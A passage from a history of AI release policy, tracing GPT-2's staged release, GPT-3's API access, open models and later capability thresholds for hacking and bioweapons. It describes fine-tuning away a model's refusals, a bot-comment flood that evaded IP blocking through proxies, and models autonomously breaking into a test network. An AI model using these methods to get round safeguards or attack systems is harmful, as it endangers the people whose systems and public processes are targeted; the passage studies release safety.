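They said they published because many other people could do what two students had done, and because language models were the best available means of detecting text from language models. They had emailed the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and received no answer, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy team. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats their work as proof that a skilled bad actor with enough computing power could have done the same. Their work is good evidence about the skill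 required but weaker evidence about the money, since Google was paying. Google had, however, asked Leahy nothing about his project when it first gave him access.

Google had a commercial motive to help the students. It designs its own chips for training AI models, and for a while these were by far the easiest way to train a model like GPT-2. Every published copy of GPT-2 would encourage companies to rent the chips. Gokaslan recalled that the Google team was happy to help but wanted the students to release their model quietly, because it did not want press reports that Google was handing out computing power for dangerous purposes.

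In August, the chipmaker NVIDIA announced a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the original. It published the training code, which advertised its hardware, but did not release the weights. "Cameron" thought NVIDIA withheld them to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings. Gokaslan said that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could train such a model.

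In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. Users could choose the style of CTRL's text, including that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories, whereas critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to a propagandist. The Salesforce researchers asked users not to promote violence or hate with CTRL, but conceded that the request had no legal force. They argued that publishing would let others check their work and prepare defences, and that scientists could not be expected to police themselves. They had not discussed the release with OpenAI, but had discussed it with the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit that later wrote guidance on publishing AI research.

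Several organisations held off releasing large models. Hugging Face, a company that normally published its work freely, said in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same, although it thought OpenAI overrated the danger of fake news. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for a paper on detection and did not publish the model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

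Shevlane thinks companies found it easier to hold back because they review papers before publication, can forbid a release, and employ lawyers and press officers who worry about scandals. The students at Brown had nobody to stop them. One group was enough to make the model public, so the others' restraint delayed this only until August.

### How much time OpenAI gained

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. Four months is roughly when Zellers began emailing Grover to researchers, and seven months is roughly when Salesforce released CTRL. The Brown students released their copy six months and eight days after OpenAI's announcement.

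These figures apply to someone who could download a model but not train one. A well-funded group with good engineers could have had its own model much sooner, since Zellers's team needed less than two months. The delay never applied to the smallest model and ended in May for the next smallest.

If the Cornell scores are a fair guide, GPT-2 improved more than three times as much between 355 million and 774 million parameters as it did between 774 million and 1.5 billion. OpenAI released the 774-million model on 20 August, so the larger model it withheld until 5 November would have given a propagandist little noticeable improvement. Equivalent models were also available elsewhere for most of that time.

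Opinions differed on whether the staged release was worthwhile. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that it had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Cohen thought that withholding the model had slowed work on countermeasures more than it had slowed copying. His own project and Grover support this view, since both teams had wanted to study GPT-2 and built a substitute when they could not get adequate access. Wider access for researchers might have delayed public copies further, but would also have created more chances for a leak.

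Delays of this kind are temporary. By 2024, a programmer could train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

### Looking for misuse

OpenAI sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers. People in the lowest tier had little skill or money and acted out of ideology or curiosity. Those in the middle tier could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a tool for filling websites with spam. The top tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups that have long-term aims and often work for governments.

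To watch for misuse, OpenAI monitored online forums where people organise abuse and disinformation campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report that some users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, and that this discussion had died down by May. These users seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI found some interest in using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written software to do this or carried out an attack.

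The timing suggests that OpenAI's warning, or at least the headlines about it, drew the attention of some of the people the company was worried about, though they do not appear to have been very capable.

Monitoring forums is a reasonable way to observe the bottom two tiers, whose members ask each other for help in public. It reveals almost nothing about the top tier, which the staged release also did least to hinder. OpenAI knew that several governments were experimenting with language models, but a state agency that trained or downloaded a text generator would have no reason to mention it on a forum.

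The best-documented attack with GPT-2 came from Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard undergraduate who wanted to prevent such attacks. He had learned how much advocacy groups valued the comments that the public can send to federal agencies about proposed rules. In *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), he told the Harvard Gazette that he wanted the agencies to understand the potential consequences of their policies.

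The fake comments on net neutrality in 2017 were crude and, unlike GPT-2's output, made from templates. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* reports that about 96% of the 22 million comments came from programs that swapped words in a template. A sentence with eight slots and three choices for each can appear in 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. That is enough to avoid exact duplicates, but anyone who looks for the pattern can find it.

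Weiss chose a consultation on changes to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people with low incomes. He fine-tuned GPT-2 on 18,896 comments about similar plans in other states, after replacing the names of places and governors with Idaho's. The model generated 179,034 comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that seemed most coherent and relevant. Some made legal or economic arguments, and others described invented sick daughters and careers in social work.

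Between 26 and 30 October 2019, a program on an old laptop submitted all 1,001 fake comments. After 897 comments, the website stopped accepting connections from Weiss's IP address, so the program sent the rest through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt. The fakes made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the agency received. When the consultation ended, Weiss told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

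He then tested whether people could spot the fake comments. From 198 volunteers he kept the 108 who could recognise obviously machine-written comments, paid them extra for accuracy, and showed each one 20 comments drawn from 50 fake and 50 other submissions. They were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random.

Weiss had used the 124-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish in February, so the staged release could not have prevented an attack like this. The 355-million and 774-million models were also public by October, but he did not need them, because short comments on a single subject are easy to imitate after fine-tuning and he could discard the bad ones. He rejected about half, the same share as the paid commenter checking GPT-2's work in the earlier example. This took little work, and someone less concerned with quality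 could have skipped it.

The experiment also shows that some of the people at risk had done little to prepare. Eight months after OpenAI's warning, one laptop could still send hundreds of comments to a federal website. Weiss recommended a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve more easily than programs can. It would have worked without anyone having to detect synthetic text, and it would also have worked against the crude programs of 2017.

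It is less clear how much harm such comments do. Agencies must consider the relevant points people raise, but they don't have to act on any single comment, so a thousand fakes repeating familiar arguments may change nothing. A legal study, *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, concluded that such comments were not a crisis for regulators and generally did not undermine the process, but that agencies should take measures against them.

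### What the absence of misuse means

In November OpenAI said only that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Most of what it had observed concerned the smaller models, because the largest had not yet been released. The lack of strong evidence is also consistent with several explanations. GPT-2 may have been of little use to attackers, the delay may have kept a useful tool from them, or they may have used it without anyone noticing.

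Suppose the monitoring had a 95% chance of finding nothing if GPT-2 was useless to attackers, and an 80% chance if it was useful but the delay was working. Finding nothing would then favour the first explanation over the second by a factor of less than 1.2. The result therefore gave people little reason to change their minds between February and November, whether they had believed the danger was real or thought it was hype.

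The period after the full release is more informative, because if the delay had been holding back misuse, misuse should have increased once anyone could download the full model. Apart from demonstrations like Weiss's, there is little public record of misuse. This supports the critics who thought GPT-2 was too weak to matter much, but only moderately, because synthetic text is hard to identify and attackers soon had better models to choose from.

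Clark came to see it as partly a mistake about timing. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which he recalls a saying among financial traders that "the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent", meaning that a person can be right about what will happen and still be badly wrong about when.

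## From delayed release to controlled access, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 but not those of its next language model, GPT-3. The new model, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. In June, OpenAI began to offer access to it through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sent text to OpenAI's computers, which ran GPT-3 and returned a continuation.

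### Why OpenAI sold access

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this when it announced the service. The first was that paying customers would help fund its research, including its work on safety and policy. The second was that running the models took so much money and expertise that hardly anyone except larger companies could have used a downloaded copy. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights take up 350 GB, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold.

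The third reason was misuse. OpenAI could change or withdraw access to a service if somebody found a harmful use for it, but it could do nothing about copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

All three reasons supported the same decision, so the decision is poor evidence of which one mattered most. OpenAI had earned nothing by withholding GPT-2, and eventually published it. With GPT-3, paying customers gave OpenAI a reason to keep the weights private whether or not the model proved dangerous. In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. The 2018 report had warned that companies might use security as an excuse for secrecy, though OpenAI did state its commercial motive and list it first.

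### How the service limited misuse

OpenAI first gave access to a small group of testers, including Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. Customers who wanted to launch an application had to pass a review, in which OpenAI asked who would use it, how risky it was and what they planned to do about misuse. OpenAI worried most about open-ended applications, which let people produce large amounts of any text they like. Customers could reduce the risk, for example, by having a person check the output or by limiting the application to one subject.

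*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains how a customer could use GPT-3 to build a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics. The customer's program adds each user's question to the end of a fixed text of sample questions and answers. Two samples are mathematics questions with correct answers, and a third is a question about the 1996 American presidential election, followed by a polite refusal. GPT-3 tends to continue a pattern, so it will probably refuse other questions unrelated to mathematics. OpenAI could see the fixed text and could in theory notice if the customer later made the chatbot more open-ended.

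Once an application was running, OpenAI could monitor it and limit how many requests it made. The company cut off customers for spam, harassment, deliberate deception, radicalisation and astroturfing.

The arrangement closely resembled the central access licensing described in the 2018 report as a way to give everyone a capability without giving them the underlying technology. But OpenAI picked its first customers and reviewed their plans, which was closer to the report's idea of sharing within a trusted group.

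Controlling access to a new model prevents only the harm that people could not already do with older ones, as the fake Medicaid comments of 2019 illustrate. To fine-tune GPT-3 for his experiment, Max Weiss would have had to send OpenAI nearly 19,000 comments about Medicaid, and a reviewer might have asked why. But GPT-2 was still free to download, and even its smallest version had been good enough for the experiment.

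A customer could also lie about an application, or use the model's answers to copy it, as the 2018 report had warned. Shevlane suggests making copying harder by limiting the number of requests.

The controls also kept researchers out. OpenAI ran an academic access programme, but by September 2020 it had admitted very few of its tens of thousands of applicants. Its early partners included the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, where the Grover team had built its own model after failing to get adequate access to GPT-2.

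### The misuse OpenAI saw

As GPT-2 spread, OpenAI had looked for misuse by reading online forums. With GPT-3, it could see how customers used the model, because every request passed through its computers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), with Brundage as first author, reports that the company had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3.

OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations (organised campaigns to sway public opinion) and for people using Codex, a related model that writes code, to generate malicious software. It found a much wider range of misuse. Some customers wrote spam promoting dubious medical products, and others used GPT-3 to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen such uses or not expected them to be so common.

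OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tried allowing longer texts, it found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It came to believe that short posts that spread or draw attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. In 2019, Eric Zelikman had similarly worried more about masses of fake comments than about fake articles.

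OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It said it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less strictly than it might have because it at first thought of the model as an internal research project.

This account is the first good evidence that people other than researchers would misuse a text generator, but it is much weaker evidence that disinformation was rare. OpenAI did not say how many of the hundreds were propagandists, how many customers it had in total, or how much misuse it might have missed. The people it caught were probably more careless than the people it had feared, because a careful propagandist would have good reason to avoid a service that reviews applications and monitors requests, while a spammer may not mind losing an account.

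By March 2022 OpenAI had ended the waiting list because it was confident enough in its monitoring, and anyone in a supported country could sign up.

### When publishing helps attackers

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe had published a framework for such decisions a few months before GPT-3 appeared. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, they ask whether a publication does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others protect themselves.

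A publication helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have obtained the same knowledge anyway. It therefore makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new idea mainly helps strong research teams, code helps weaker programmers, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. When OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 but withheld the weights, it gave more help to imitators who could afford to train their own model than to those who could not.

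Defenders also have to be able to use the knowledge, and it has to be new to them. In addition, somebody must have the resources to look for a defence, a good defence must exist, and people must be able to adopt it at a reasonable cost. These conditions explain why Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI differed from computer security:

| | A flaw in a program | Software that imitates voices |
|---|---|---|
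| Would attackers discover it anyway? | Often, because programs have many flaws and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery | Less often, because few people outside AI research could make the original discovery |
| Is there a good defence? | Programmers can often repair the flaw completely within weeks | A program may detect fake voices, but somebody would have to monitor calls, and it would sometimes flag real people |
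| Can the defence spread? | Many programs update themselves over the internet | People would have to stop trusting familiar voices |

The danger from fake voices was already real, since criminals had recently used one to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone.

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a dispute that began in 2003, when a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing flaws was normal in his field. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were making a similar mistake when they borrowed arguments for openness from computer security.

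They also rejected the argument, made by the students who copied GPT-2, that holding back is pointless because somebody else will publish soon. They wanted researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This rule works well if other researchers follow it, but if they do not, a careful laboratory gives up the benefits of publishing and protects nobody for long.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would be bad for security in a significant fraction of the cases where AI research could be misused. They left out the other benefits of publishing, such as faster scientific progress, so their conclusion does not settle whether researchers should publish.

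### Structured access

In 2022 Shevlane went further, arguing that the debate about publication had focused too narrowly on which information to share. A model's weights are information, but they are also a tool when run on a suitable computer, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Some laboratories already print DNA for customers in this way, and have to check each order in case the customer wants to make a weapon. Shevlane calls this approach structured access and gives GPT-3 as an early example.

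Shevlane thought that publishing only part of a model was a poor way to prevent misuse, because users end up with either too little to do anything or enough to do whatever they like. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online had the complete chatbot, while everyone else had nothing that worked. He criticised the staged release of GPT-2 on similar grounds. The smaller models were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it.

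Structured access requires controls on how people use a model and on whether they can alter or copy it, because someone who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards. Outside researchers could still study a model's inner workings by sending the developer a program that analyses them. The developer could run the program and return only the results.

One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubted that publishing a model spreads power as widely as people assume, because everyone who downloads it can use it but has no say in how others do. The people who benefit most may also be those who already have power. For example, an employer can use AI to monitor employees, who could hardly install the same system to monitor their employer.

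This is a good reply to the claim that open release automatically makes society more equal. It is less reassuring about structured access, because the outside rules were still only a proposal and OpenAI decided who could use GPT-3 and for what.

### Guidance on publishing

The Partnership on AI, the industry-backed non-profit that Salesforce had consulted about CTRL, spent two years discussing publication with researchers and others. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes two recommendations to each of three groups:

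- **Researchers** should describe the likely consequences of their work in their papers, along with its purpose and the computing power it took, and should make a habit of discussing those consequences.
- **Research leaders** should review possible harms early, while a project is still easy to change, and commend people who point them out.
- **Conferences and journals** should judge how thoroughly authors have considered the consequences, and should have a separate panel decide what to do about risky papers.

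The panel could remove details from a paper, release the work in stages or give the code only to approved people. The Partnership wanted to keep this decision separate from ordinary peer review because judging harms and finding ways to reduce them takes different expertise from judging the quality of research. It also warned against basing the decision only on the risks that authors list, since authors who fear rejection may play them down. The Partnership admitted that its advice could backfire, because a published list of possible misuses might give criminals ideas and a review that missed something important might make people feel safer than they were.

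NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, was already doing some of this in 2020, when it asked authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work. But the Partnership's guidance dealt mainly with research papers, and GPT-3 was also a product. The Partnership acknowledged that AI products had no established safety standards like those in aviation. *Best practices for deploying language models*, from OpenAI and other developers, later partly addressed this gap. Like the Partnership's guidance, it is voluntary, and it advises companies to document their models' weaknesses and publish what they learn about misuse.

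### The case for open models

In July 2020, a month after OpenAI announced its service, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up an online chat group, which they called EleutherAI, for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 publicly. Leahy was the student who had decided a year earlier to keep his copy of GPT-2 private. Stella Biderman, another leading member, later told the US Senate that the founders thought withholding GPT-3 was holding back research on its abilities, limits and biases.

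EleutherAI published a large collection of training text called the Pile at the end of 2020. It then released increasingly large models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022.

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, an undated post, defends this policy on safety grounds. Some safety research, such as work on how a model produces its answers, is possible only with the weights, and EleutherAI wanted researchers to do it while models were still too weak to be a catastrophic danger. It also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed wealthy organisations that they could get such a model simply by building a bigger one. In its view, selling access through an API had much in common with "security theatre", meaning measures that give the appearance of protection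 but little actual protection.

The 99% figure is a guess, and the argument relies on a second guess, that the most dangerous 1% of attackers cause more than 99% of the harm. If that is true, keeping the weights from ordinary spammers prevents very little harm. Shevlane and Dafoe thought it was a mistake to consider only the most capable attackers. OpenAI's experience partly supports them, because hundreds of people tried to misuse GPT-3 and most of them presumably could not have built it. But OpenAI never measured how much harm they would have done, so the disagreement remained unresolved.

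EleutherAI said it would keep a model with a quadrillion parameters private, because nobody could know what it might be able to do. EleutherAI and OpenAI therefore agreed that some models should stay private, but disagreed about whether GPT-3 was one of them.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, added that people who opposed releasing language models were happy to use the models themselves. They thought that companies and governments were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm. Their strongest evidence was for the benefits of release, since they could list published studies that had relied on earlier public releases to examine the limits and ethics of language models. Research on GPT-3 was harder because access cost money and the training data was private. They also expected their release to do little to speed up the race for more capable AI,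 because the leading laboratories already had better models. They noted that this argument might not apply to other releases.

The largest open project was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. A French public grant paid for the computing (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered to take part. The contributors included Aaron Gokaslan, who had copied GPT-2 as a student, and Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release.

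Le Scao and colleagues were concerned about who makes decisions about a model as well as who gets it. They compared developers' choices to regulations because both shape people's lives, but companies can make their choices without consulting anyone. Most large models, for instance, were trained mainly on English text. BLOOM's training text covered 46 human languages, and the team published an account of how it had made its choices. BLOOM's contributors had a say in its design, which partly answers Shevlane's point that downloading a model gives people no say over it. But the contributors were 1,200 volunteers rather than the public as a whole, and once people had downloaded BLOOM, the contributors had no more control over those copies than OpenAI had over downloaded copies of GPT-2.

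BLOOM appeared about two years after GPT-3, whereas the public had waited only about six months for a copy of GPT-2. Withholding GPT-3's weights therefore caused a much longer delay than the staged release had, probably in large part because a model of this size cost so much to train. Several companies had meanwhile built very large models themselves, so the delay mattered most to people who could not build one.

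### A scale of release

By 2023 Solaiman had moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the options on a scale with six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or selected results | Imagen, Google's image generator |
| Staged release | More access over time | GPT-2 |
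| Hosted access | A web page or chat program where they can enter requests | Midjourney, an image generator |
| API access | A connection for their own programs | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model, but not everything that went into it | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The model, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J and BLOOM |

The scale includes ways to use a model without having a copy, which the 2018 report's diagram left out. Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it describes a timetable, while the other levels describe what people can do. Solaiman placed each system according to its original release and noted that GPT-2 would now count as downloadable.

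Systems do not always stay at the level of access their developers choose. Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for a while before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. An API can also reveal more than its owner intends. Outsiders used a testing tool from EleutherAI to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI was selling.

Solaiman found that developers restricted access to language models more often after the staged release of GPT-2. Most models with fewer than six billion parameters were relatively open, while large companies tended to keep their most powerful models closed. This does not show that GPT-2 caused the change. Larger models may pose greater risks, but they also cost more to train and are worth more to sell, so a company with no interest in safety might also have kept them closed.

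Solaiman did not recommend a single level of access for every system. Outsiders can examine an open model more easily, but its use is harder to control. BLOOM's licence, for example, prohibits certain harmful uses, but the model's owners cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, and going to court is slow and expensive. Closed models are easier to control but concentrate power in a few companies. Even limited access can expose problems quickly. In 2022 Meta withdrew an online demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after users pointed out that it could generate disinformation. Solaiman wanted people from many fields to help decide how to release such systems, but noted that nobody had a clear standard for when one was safe enough for the public.

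## Release decisions tied to capability tests, 2023 to 2026

Solaiman noted in 2023 that nobody had a clear standard for when a model was safe enough for the public. Later that year, two of the leading developers wrote such standards for the worst harms. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December.

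### Thresholds written in advance

Both documents began with much the same procedure. The company names a harm, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people. It then describes an ability that would make the harm much more likely, such as guiding someone with an ordinary science degree through making the weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add adequate safeguards before release or hold the model back.

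A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if it was far enough below a capability threshold for ordinary precautions to be enough, or if it had passed the threshold and Anthropic had put stronger precautions in place. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The company added filters for questions about such weapons, tightened its security against theft of the model's weights, and released the model.

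OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Each has two thresholds. OpenAI reserves "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open unprecedented new ones. For hacking, they work roughly like this:

| Level | What the model could do | What OpenAI requires |
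|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws | Adequate safeguards before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Adequate safeguards during development too |

For GPT-2, OpenAI listed four possible misuses but did not say what evidence of them would justify withholding a model. It also had few options between publishing the weights and keeping them private. With controlled access, a developer can now let some people use a model despite a worrying test result.

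The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered persuasion, the harm that had worried the company most in 2019, but the second version dropped it, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI now deals with propaganda through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI could not leave the problem to society, even though society had to do part of the work. But a model met the old Critical threshold for persuasion only if it could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interests. GPT-2 would not have come close, because its stories had barely moved readers' opinions on policy.

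A written threshold still leaves a lot to the company's judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes two gaps that later mattered in 2026: OpenAI did not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and it had not worked out what to do about a Critical model.

Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to pause. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It replaced that version in February 2026, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful competitors would carry on and the world might end up less safe. Bostrom had described the same race a decade earlier. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, contains recommendations for the whole industry,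 a roadmap of safety goals, risk reports with outside review, and commitments that take account of competitors. It gives outsiders more information than they had in 2023 but fewer firm commitments to hold the company to.

### gpt-oss and the retrained model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The two models have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. None of the controls on OpenAI's hosted models would work on a downloaded copy. Sam Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, pointing out that OpenAI could not take the weights back.

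Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore tested how dangerous a capable attacker might make gpt-oss. It fine-tuned one copy of the larger model to be as useful as possible for biological threats, training it on biology problems and giving it a web browser. It trained another copy on hacking contests, where the model has to break into a computer to find a hidden piece of text.

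OpenAI compared the retrained copies of gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold, and with the best open-weight models already available. The copies did worse than o3. The biology copy was perhaps slightly ahead of the other open-weight models, but not by enough to change what an attacker could do. OpenAI had outside experts review the method, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after hostile training, and released the model.

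This was a big improvement on 2019, when the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 for extremist propaganda after OpenAI had already released the smaller versions, and no decision was tied to their results. A fixed threshold also addresses a weakness in how OpenAI judged the last GPT-2 model, which was by how little it added to the one before. Many small steps will eventually reach a fixed threshold, but they may never look alarming if each developer only compares its model with what others have already published. The comparison with o3 was therefore the more important of the two.

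OpenAI's test of gpt-oss could cover only the attackers OpenAI could imitate. Someone may find a better way to train the model in 2028, when the weights will still be available. The test also covered only biology and hacking, so it did not measure the risk of fake comments or phishing.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available because of its hacking ability. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's researchers also asked models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts,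 while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They were to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

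The 2018 report had proposed sharing dangerous results within trusted groups, and a program that finds software flaws fits that proposal. Sharing works much better for such a program than it would have for GPT-2, because the partners can fix the flaws they find and the fixes reach everyone who updates a phone or browser. Kenan Malik's complaint about a select few still applies, since one company chose the members, several of them among the richest firms in the world, and a small business that wrote its own software had to wait.

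Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. The best-known case of withholding since GPT-2 was therefore also a judgement made outside any formal rule. Anthropic did have far better evidence for its decision, because the maintainers of OpenBSD could confirm that the flaw was real, whereas nobody in 2019 could check OpenAI's warning about impersonation.

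### The Astra models and the Zero Energy test

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had hacking ability at the Critical level, OpenAI's highest threshold. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests.

Under the framework, a Critical rating does not permanently bar OpenAI from releasing the model. On 1 September the company said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This avoids a problem with the staged release of GPT-2, in which the smaller models were worse at everything. The approach works only as long as customers cannot get around the safeguards and make the public version do what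 the testers' version does.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured what Astra could do with those safeguards off. AISI had previously tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, but the network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had planted a way in.

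The institute then spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It follows many of the practices that security experts recommend and has no planted route, so AISI did not know in advance whether anyone could break in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models did so in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

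| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

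If a model's true chance of success is p, it succeeds in 12 independent runs in a row with probability p¹². That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.78, so 12 successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true rate were much below 78%. The calculation applies only to this one network, though, and an attacker would face a different network each time.

The conditions also favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. A real company may notice an intruder well within 15 hours. Another outside test used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category.

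Even so, AISI judged that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results also bear on the 2018 report's argument about cost, because $168 is less than a human expert would charge for a morning's work. The company's control over the model keeps ordinary criminals from using it at that price.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it, and published the details on 1 December, after the launch. Outside researchers at Cornell had also evaluated the largest GPT-2 before its release.

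### Cryptographic weaknesses

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld knowledge as well as models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so a small change to the code cannot correct them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

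Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. On 2 December the National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and does not share these weaknesses.

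This is much closer to responsible disclosure than the release of GPT-2 was. As with the DNS flaw Dan Kaminsky found in 2008, those affected can protect their systems while the details are withheld. But Kaminsky needed about a month of secrecy, and replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government offices takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward to the first half of 2027, but most organisations have fewer engineers to do the work.

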